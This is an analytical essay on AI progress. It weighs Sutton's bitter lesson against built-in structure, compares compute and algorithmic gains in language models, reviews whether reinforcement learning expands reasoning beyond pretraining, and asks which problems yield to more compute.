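Rotated training examples illustrate Brooks's reply to Sutton. An engineer who rotates every molecule gives the network knowledge of rotation just as surely as one who builds it into the weights. Brooks makes the same point about colour. A network once classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. The network lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour under different lighting. Brooks thinks that labelling enough images to teach it colour constancy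 builds in as much knowledge as adding a stage that corrects for the light.

He concludes that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, energy and computing bills, and not only the kind of ingenuity that Sutton wants to avoid. That is a fair standard, but it doesn't always favour structure. According to the tutorial on equivariance, the scarcest resource in large industrial projects is often people's time to develop and debug a model. Rotating the training data takes a few lines of code, whereas an equivariant network can take months to get right.

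Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, answered Sutton in a series of tweets. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) lists them, along with Brooks's essay, among the noteworthy criticisms. Whiteson agreed that researchers had discarded most of the knowledge they once tried to build in. But he argued that modern systems succeed partly because of the knowledge researchers kept, such as convolution, and that they should ask which knowledge to build in, not whether to build it in.

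The evidence since then mostly fits Whiteson's version, but it also shows that built-in structure that has lasted can still be replaced. Convolution was on his list, and vision transformers learned from data much of what it builds in. One reader of Brooks's essay suggested a good test for new built-in knowledge, which is that it should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Rotational symmetry meets this test for molecules. The assumption that nearby pixels belong together meets it for most photographs but not for QR codes.

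This is also true of hybrids, which build in an assumption without imposing it on the whole network. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, putting a convolutional network in front of a vision transformer helped slightly when compute was low, but the benefit vanished for larger models. A year later, *CoAtNet* (2021) combined the two more thoroughly and matched the best vision transformer's 90.45% accuracy with less than a quarter of the compute. A larger version reached 90.88%, still with less compute than that transformer. The training recipes weren't identical, which may explain some of the reduction in compute.

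People can also put knowledge into the training task and leave the network general. The particle physicists trained a network to identify which kind of particle had produced a spray of debris, and gave it extra tasks such as working out which tracks came from the same point. The extra tasks made each training step use more compute, but the network still did better at the main task for the same total compute.

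## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from better methods?

The extra training tasks that helped the particle physicists are a small example of a better method. Since 2012, language models have had many such improvements, but developers have also trained them with far more compute. To compare the two contributions, researchers measure both in terms of compute. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same performance.

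Suppose a new method needs a quarter of the compute that an old one needs to reach the same level of error. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If a developer adopts it and also uses ten times as much compute, the result is as good as the old method would have produced with 40 times the original compute. Because the two factors multiply, we compare their logarithms. Log₁₀ 10 is 1 and log₁₀ 4 is about 0.6, so compute accounts for 1/1.6 of the improvement, or about 62%.

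### An accounting for language models

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law with the added assumption that, for each year that passes, a network behaves as if it were a fixed percentage larger and had a fixed percentage more training data.

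"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models", by Ho and colleagues, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times. They estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Since 22,000 is 10^4.3 and a million is 10^6, compute's share of the total orders of magnitude is 6/10.3, or 58%. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the growth in compute at seven orders of magnitude, which makes the share 7/11.3, or 62%. Either way, compute accounts for about 60% of the progress and methods for about 40%.

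Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive. They didn't see a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, anywhere in their data, and they don't claim that a tiny modern model could match a huge old one. They also couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement in prediction itself among its causes. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the causes of a result one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each cause its average contribution. Bigger networks and more data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods for 5–40%. The share from better methods fell over time, from about 41% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one to 7% of the improvement between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Their preferred explanation is that developers began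 to increase compute faster than researchers could improve the methods.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

If methods really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to find the innovations responsible. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using experiments called ablations. They started with a small modern transformer, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error.

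Most of the components mattered little. A newer activation function, the formula each unit in the network applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. Moving a step that keeps the numbers in a stable range gave 1.87, and a better procedure for adjusting the weights gave 1.67.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted that the modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer, but it needed only 7.9 times less. For the changes made since the first transformers, the predicted reduction was 3.55 times and the actual reduction was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much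 engines have improved. Multiplying published gains for single innovations probably exaggerates progress in the same way.

The team couldn't test everything, so it used generous published figures for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and one other design change. Even with these included, the total gain for small models was only about 76-fold.

They found much of what was missing when they trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, because the transformer's lead grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible error, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times the compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. If those exponents hold, each tenfold increase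 in the transformer's compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4. Undoing four of the main changes since 2017 lowered the transformer's exponent only to 0.089.

Balancing network size against the amount of training text also became more valuable with scale. Early advice led developers to train overly large networks on too little text, which wasted more compute as their budgets grew. At 2023 budgets, correcting the balance would have had the same effect as using about 3.7 times as much compute.

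Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

- the move from LSTMs to early transformers gives 352 times;
- the better balance between network size and data gives 3.7 times;
- everything that doesn't depend on scale gives 2.6 times.

Before rounding, these factors multiply to 3,360. The first two multiply to about 1,300, so they account for 88% of that gain on a log scale (log 1,300 / log 3,360). The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small innovations, or slightly wrong exponents could explain the difference.

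The estimate depends heavily on the exponents, which come from small experiments. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. Reaching 2023 budgets means extending the line over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimated total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times with the curve held to the measured result at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to over 2 million times without that constraint. Researchers have also spent far less effort on learning how to scale LSTMs than transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap.

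I therefore put little trust in the figure of 3,360, and I think the true value could be anywhere from several hundred to tens of thousands. I trust the finding that the transformer's lead grows with scale much more, because it appears within the range the paper measured. The paper also cites an earlier study that found the same pattern in speech models.

### Why compute and ideas can't be cleanly separated

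When a method gives its full benefit only at scale, there is no single answer to how much credit it deserves. In a hypothetical case, a new method is equivalent to having 10 times as much compute at the old budget, and 1,000 times as much at a budget ten million times larger. A developer who adopts both the method and the larger budget gets what the old method would have achieved with 10^10 times the original compute, which leaves ten orders of magnitude to divide between the method and the added compute.

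Compute alone would have contributed seven of the ten orders of magnitude, and the method alone would have contributed one. The other two required both, so the split depends on which we suppose came first. If the developer adopted the method first, the method contributes one order of magnitude (10%) and compute contributes nine. If the budget grew first, the method contributes three (30%) and compute contributes seven. A Shapley value would average the method's two shares to get 20%, but this is only a convention.

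The same problem affects the 60/40 split, which comes from a fit in which methods improve at a steady rate over time, whatever the compute budget. If much of that improvement came from the transformer's advantage over LSTMs growing as budgets grew, then some of the 40% credited to methods required both the transformer and the extra compute.

This pattern fits Sutton's argument fairly well, because the transformer makes good use of extra compute. But it also suggests that AI needs more than compute, because someone had to invent the transformer before extra compute could achieve so much.

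Measured rates of progress also depend on which older method we compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. If developers train one every year with a growing budget and the same design, efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice that of an ordinary transformer, so the second comparison shows no progress. A forecaster who sees only the 63% figure could easily conclude that researchers were finding better methods every year.

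This example assumes a constant gain of 2, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP, with the gain growing with compute in both. If either is right, progress measured against an ordinary transformer isn't zero, and even more of the historical gain depends on scale.

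The choice of target has a similar effect. In earlier work on image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* showed that this choice could change the estimated rate by a factor of about ten. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods look unimportant. But a hard target may be out of reach for old methods however much compute they use, and then all the progress seems to come from new methods.

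Scale also affects which ideas researchers find. An idea that works only in large models can look useless in a small experiment, and an idea that works in a small experiment can fail in a large model. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Part of the benefit of a larger compute budget is that researchers can find out which ideas work at large scale.

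### How much of the improvement was better data?

"Methods" in these accounts covers everything except the amount of compute, including the choice of training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested model designs and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one publicly documented model design and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

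At the largest compute budget, six years of better data improved results as much as 12 times more compute would have, and six years of better designs as much as 3.7 times more. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 text came from far more of the web, and a trained classifier selected text likely to improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement affect test scores mostly independently. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap, much as Gundlach's did. The separate gains of 12 times and 3.7 times multiply to 44, but their joint estimate of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years.

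They warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Much of that work made bigger compute budgets usable by keeping large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, so an experiment with small budgets shows almost none of its benefit. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all.

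If data really did contribute more than design, that supports Brooks's point that people still put in knowledge when they assemble the training data.

### How fast are methods improving now?

Estimates of the yearly gain differ enormously:

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | score on ten easy tests, small budgets | 1.6 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | error in predicting text, compared with an LSTM | 2.1 times |
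| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | error in predicting text | about 3 times |

More recent figures, which use broader tests of ability, are higher. One comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so they can't track progress for long. The team's solution was to put models and tests on one scale, using the formula:

score = σ(a × (C − D))

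C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a depends on how much the difficulty of the test's questions varies. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. No model took all the tests, but models that took several make it possible to put all the models and tests on one scale. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

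The researchers' main estimate was that the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range of 2 to 50. Two other ways of analysing the data gave factors of about 10 and 20.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a still higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gives more weight to the lines MIRI trusts more puts the factor at about 60. For the following year, MIRI expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

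MIRI was measuring catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because a developer who is catching up can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. Estimates like this usually don't count the compute used to train the large model. Such gains reduce the compute needed for existing abilities, but do much less to help anyone build the first model with a new ability.

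Trend lines fitted to a handful of models are also very noisy. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that monthly rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year. MIRI's figures also include training after pretraining, which the 2024 estimate excludes, and some of the newer models do more calculation each time someone uses them. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests.

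*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies a different weakness in the 2024 estimate. The fit assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Suppose instead that one developer's methods are ten times as efficient as its rival's, so it gets the same result with a tenth of the compute. A researcher who sees only the compute and the results will conclude that extra compute made no difference that year. The fit will then attribute too little of the progress between years to compute and too much to methods.

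The estimate of progress from better methods could be too high or too low. People often cite Whitfill for the view that it is too high, and Epoch AI says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. But if the developers with the best methods also have the biggest budgets, the estimate wrongly attributes some of the gains from methods to compute, which makes it too low. Leading laboratories probably have both, though cheap models from efficient newcomers bias the estimate upward.

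Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, called Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His own best guess, allowing for every stage of training, is still that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. He finds this rate strange because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between two designs that aren't very different. He suspects that better data and a few innovations that help more at larger scale both contributed, but isn't sure they explain the whole gain.

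## Can more sampling and reinforcement learning take a language model beyond its pretraining?

Ho's tenfold yearly gain covers every stage of training, including the reinforcement learning that developers now add after pretraining. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a language model to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a checker marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve any problem that it couldn't already solve occasionally.

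### Sampling as a search

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. If the text is a maths problem, those probabilities are a learned prior over written solutions. The model samples its answer one token at a time, so its attempts vary. If a fraction p of the attempts are right, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, as in any search that samples from a prior.

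Researchers measure this with pass@k, or coverage, which is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of falling within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems language models solve when they get many attempts at each one. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tried to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite, and each project's own tests checked the fixes. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system available at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

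If every bug had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of them. In fact, 250 attempts fixed 56%, so the chance must vary enormously between bugs. A coverage curve mostly reflects how many problems have a one in ten chance of being solved per attempt, how many have one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on.

Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A sideways shift on that axis means that the worse model needs a constant multiple of the better model's attempts to reach the same coverage. Within a family, then, a better model behaves roughly like a worse one with a fixed number of extra bits of prior information.

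More sampling only helps if something can pick out a correct attempt. On a set of maths problems without an automatic checker, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scores answers, accuracy only rose from 40.5% to 41.4%, because both methods often failed to pick a correct attempt.

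### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used coverage to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce.

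Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. They tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

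One attempt after reinforcement learning is worth about four attempts before it. By that measure, reinforcement learning added about two bits of prior information. The ratio is nearly the same for the larger Qwen3-8B. Pretraining supplies much more, since a model that wrote random characters would never solve an AIME problem.

Two bits can still help a user a lot. The base model's four attempts match the trained model's single attempt only if a perfect checker picks out the correct answer, and most users don't have such a checker. Reinforcement learning uses a checker during training to produce a model that is more reliable without one afterwards.

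Whether reinforcement learning expands what a language model can do also depends on how many attempts we allow. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the base model could solve anything by brute force. Most of the studies in this debate stop at 256 or 1,024 attempts.

### Why a batch of failures teaches so little

GRPO, a common training method, has the model attempt the same problem several times. It weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one attempt in eight is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the right attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4. Training then makes the right attempt more likely.

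If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens on the hardest problems, from which the model could learn the most.

Under the 1/p rule, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will need about 125 batches of eight attempts to get a success. If the chance is one in a million, it will need about 125,000 batches. AlphaGo Zero avoided this difficulty because every game it played against itself had a winner.

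Other training methods do let a model learn something from failure. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, scored each wrong attempt −1 without comparing it with the rest of the batch, so if all eight attempts failed, training made each of them less likely. This steers the model away from mistakes it often makes but doesn't point it toward the right answer.

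Training can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve occasionally. Suppose a model has two ways to solve a type of problem and uses the first far more often. The first earns most of the rewards, so training makes it even more common and the second rarer. The model may then stop solving problems that require the second way. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. Once the model has solved a problem in one attempt out of eight, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%, so further training on that problem can't improve coverage and may reduce it elsewhere.

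### Does pass@k reward guessing?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random each time has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right within 256 attempts, and a 64% chance within 1,024. Coverage at large k may therefore overstate the ability of a base model that gives many different answers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses from the base model contained 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 after reinforcement learning.

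Guessing probably also explains an odd result in *Large Language Monkeys*. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by modern standards, answered 57% of a set of competition maths problems correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts, but no Pythia model solved any of the competitive programming problems with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues plausibly suggest that these models had seen too little code in training, but a working program is also much harder to guess than a short number.

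Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. Cai and colleagues cite this work as evidence for a more optimistic view, because reinforcement learning does seem to encourage correct reasoning on such measures. The stricter measure requires grading the reasoning, and a model used as the grader will make mistakes. Ordinary pass@k is much harder to game on problems with long answers and an exact checker, such as formal proofs, so the debate would benefit from more tests on such problems.

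The scoring rule can also distort results in the other direction. Base models scored higher when Chen and colleagues accepted any answer the model had marked as final, even if it had marked several. They conclude that some of the early gain from reinforcement learning comes from presenting answers in the expected format.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen and colleagues examined which individual problems a model gains and loses the ability to solve during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 maths problems, with 20 passes through the set, and tested it on 976 problems from other sources. The base model had solved 711 of these at least once in 256 attempts and failed the other 265 every time. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

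Some of this is luck. A model with a very small chance of solving a problem on each attempt can fail all 256 attempts in one set and succeed once in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses, so 38 gains against 152 losses is good evidence of a real loss.

The evidence for real gains is weaker. Of the 38 newly solved problems, 21 had only one correct attempt out of 256. Three had five or more, the level at which Chen and colleagues calculate that luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Earlier in training, after two passes through the training set, there were 70 newly solved problems, but again only three had five or more correct attempts. Reinforcement learning probably brought some new problems within reach here, but perhaps only a few.

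A second experiment supports the idea that ordinary training wastes effort on problems the model can already solve. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Training only on problems it had already solved could reduce coverage, with larger drops for easier problems. They then built a method that gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves. On three of four benchmarks, it kept pass@256 within half a percentage point of the base model's while still improving first-attempt accuracy. On the fourth, AIME 2025, pass@256 rose by ten points, which is only three of the test's 30 problems.

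In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a far larger, trillion-weight base model, without showing it any human-written reasoning. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening, which would mean that each camp is right about a different part of the run.

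Tang and colleagues nevertheless call pretraining a "rigid upper bound" that reinforcement learning can't exceed, and say that the early phase only woke dormant abilities. They didn't test this claim, and it would be hard to test, because someone can describe any new ability as previously dormant. Their experiment does show that coverage can rise by much more than chance fluctuations in individual problems would explain, and then stop rising under the same method.

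The size of the model made a large difference. After 3,600 training steps, the trillion-weight model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, while a 104-billion-weight model from the same series reached 71.7% after 5,200 steps. The smaller model also needed a hand-designed reward to lay out its solutions clearly and check its own work, whereas the larger one learned to do both without one. Tang and colleagues take this as support for the bitter lesson, though their training recipe still contained a fair amount of human judgement, such as a reward for correct formatting and a schedule that moved from easier problems to harder ones.

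### A few hints from a teacher

If a model is held back by a lack of first successes, a small amount of outside help should improve it a lot. Cai and colleagues tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability. They then picked 20 problems near that limit, half just within reach and half just beyond it, and trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to them. After that, they used ordinary reinforcement learning.

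Reinforcement learning with the hints raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without them lowered it by 0.5. The results without hints varied widely. Qwen3-8B's coverage of AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, which was higher than with hints, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's coverage of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 73.6% to 55.4%.

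The starting scores are suspiciously low, though. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt before training, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. Another of the five models scored only 15.2%, even though it had already learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions. Different prompts, length limits or scoring rules could cause these gaps. If so, part of the improvement may come from models learning to finish their answers and present them properly, which a few worked examples would teach well.

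The paper's count of individual problems is also hard to interpret. Across the five models, it lists a total of 538 problems that the starting models never solved, and it reports that 226 became solvable. For one model, it counts 86 unsolved problems, but its own percentages imply 53. The main comparison also lacks a model trained only on the teacher's solutions, so it can't separate their effect from that of the later reinforcement learning.

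*Ring-Zero* has cleaner evidence for the same idea. When Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-weight base model on solutions from a related trillion-weight model, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.2% when they trained it with reinforcement learning instead. The smaller model had the capacity for better reasoning, but reinforcement learning didn't produce it with the compute they used.

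Like other forms of distillation, this helps less at the frontier, where no stronger model exists. Frontier developers can still get a model's first successes from more attempts, easier versions of a problem, or human solutions.

### Can a different way of sampling replace the training?

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a base model already prefers, the same result should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete solution to a power and samples from the resulting distribution, so that likely solutions become much more likely.

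Developers already do something similar when they lower a model's "temperature", which raises the probability of each next token to a power. But the two methods can favor different first words. For example, a model might have one solution that starts with "Let", with a probability of 40%, and three that start with "Suppose", with 20% each. Lowering the temperature so that the first words' probabilities are squared makes "Suppose" more than twice as likely as "Let". Power sampling instead squares the probability of each complete solution. This gives "Let" a weight of 0.16 and "Suppose" three times 0.04, or 0.12, so the model is more likely to start with "Let", the first word of the single most likely solution.

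No computer can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximated the result by repeated rewriting. The model writes part of an answer, then rewrites it from a random point onward. The program chooses between the old and new versions at random, favouring the likelier one. Karan and Du used the fourth power of the model's probabilities. The process generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

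On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, so most of power sampling's improvement didn't need the new method. On a set of programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3%, against 53.7% after reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning had used only maths. With many attempts per problem, power sampling also solved as large a share of problems at least once as the base model did.

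Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a more demanding comparison, in which the base models already sampled at a low temperature and reinforcement learning produced a bigger gain. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18–27% of that gain across three models. On the AIME problems, it did no better overall than always choosing the most likely next token. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, which suggests one reason for the failure, since a long, repetitive text can be very probable but useless. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they tried, but in those settings reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the base model's preferences.

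To find what the training had added, they tested a hybrid of the two models. The base model generated each response, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. This substitution occurred at about 4% of positions, and the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on the AIME problems.

Most visibly, the trained model began nearly every solution with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do just this recovered 35% of the gain. The other changes were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places cut its score from 10.0% to 4.5%. About three-quarters of the changed tokens in a sample of newly successful responses were ordinary words. The base model's main weakness was choosing the right word at a few important points,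 and it could write the rest by itself.

The hybrid also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's flat coverage is therefore weaker evidence that it learned nothing new. Its choices were good enough to extend coverage when the base model supplied the variety that training had removed.

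### What each kind of compute buys

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that using about 100 times as much inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, typically raises its score from 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score only half as much, so the same improvement takes four tenfold increases instead of two, or about 10,000 times as much compute.

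On Ord's figures, ten times the reinforcement learning replaces only about three times the inference compute, whereas in Hex ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search. Training can still be the better use of compute for a model that people use a lot, as it was in Hex. But a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning is only feasible while it is a tiny part of the budget. If compute grew fivefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase in total compute would take nearly six years.

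*Ring-Zero* reports a newer test of the first half of the comparison. Tang and colleagues trained their model to answer in three modes with different length limits. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

| Mode | Average tokens per answer | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 64.0% | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 88.1% | 90.8% | 74.1% |
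| High | 20,817 | 91.0% | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Over the whole range, scores rose by 24 to 29 points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is close to Ord's 30. Most of the rise came in the first step. The second step multiplied the number of tokens by 2.6 and added one to four points, partly because scores near 90% have little room to grow.

Repeated sampling gives somewhat lower returns, even with a perfect checker. DeepSeek's success rate on software bugs rose from 15.9% to 56%, a gain of 17 points per tenfold increase in attempts. The Qwen3-4B base model gained 23 points per tenfold increase between 4 and 256 attempts.

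The figure for reinforcement learning is much less certain. When Chen and colleagues extended training from 5 passes to 20, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%. At Ord's rate, four times the training would have added about nine points. But the extra passes reused the same 7,500 problems, and the model had already learned most of what it could from them. A run with new and harder problems should do better, so the return depends on the supply of suitable problems as well as on compute.

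The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the pretrained model. Tang and colleagues' trillion-weight model uses about 8.5 times as much compute per token as their 104-billion-weight one. If the two models' answers were of similar length, the larger model's 3,600 training steps took roughly six times as much compute as the smaller model's 5,200. The larger model ended up scoring 17 points higher on AIME 2024 and 20 points higher on AIME 2025, or 22 to 26 points per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. That is more than Ord's 15 points, but only because the larger model had also taken far more compute to pretrain.

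## Which kinds of problem yield to more compute?

Most of those returns come from maths and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Other problems respond very differently to more compute, and finding a random 128-bit encryption key is an extreme case. There are 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If testing one takes 1,000 operations, a computer that performs 10^27 operations can test 10^24 keys and has about a one in 340 trillion chance of finding the right one.

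A better prior can't help either. The key came from a fair random process, so an attacker who has studied a billion other keys knows nothing about this one. A guess that is half right still fails. This holds even though the checker is perfect and answers instantly. If the device had made its key from the time of day in milliseconds, there would be only 86.4 million possible keys, and a laptop could test them all in minutes.

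Five properties largely determine how much compute helps:

| Property | A problem that has it | A problem that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap check shows whether an answer is right | a proof written for a proof-checking program | a novel |
| A check can confirm partial progress | making a program run faster | a random key |
| Past data share structure with the solution | a theorem that combines known techniques | a random key |
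| Many machines can share the work | a thousand easy Sudoku puzzles | a long simulation of colliding balls |
| Evidence arrives quickly | software, which a computer can run at once | a cancer treatment |

### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right, and the checker passes every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it passes the right one and about 100 wrong ones, so about 1% of the accepted answers are right. With a million candidates, both numbers grow a hundredfold, so the share of accepted answers that are right stays at about 1%.

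Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, t the chance that the checker passes a right candidate, and f the chance that it passes a wrong one. A system draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. Then:

chance of submitting a right answer = (tp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

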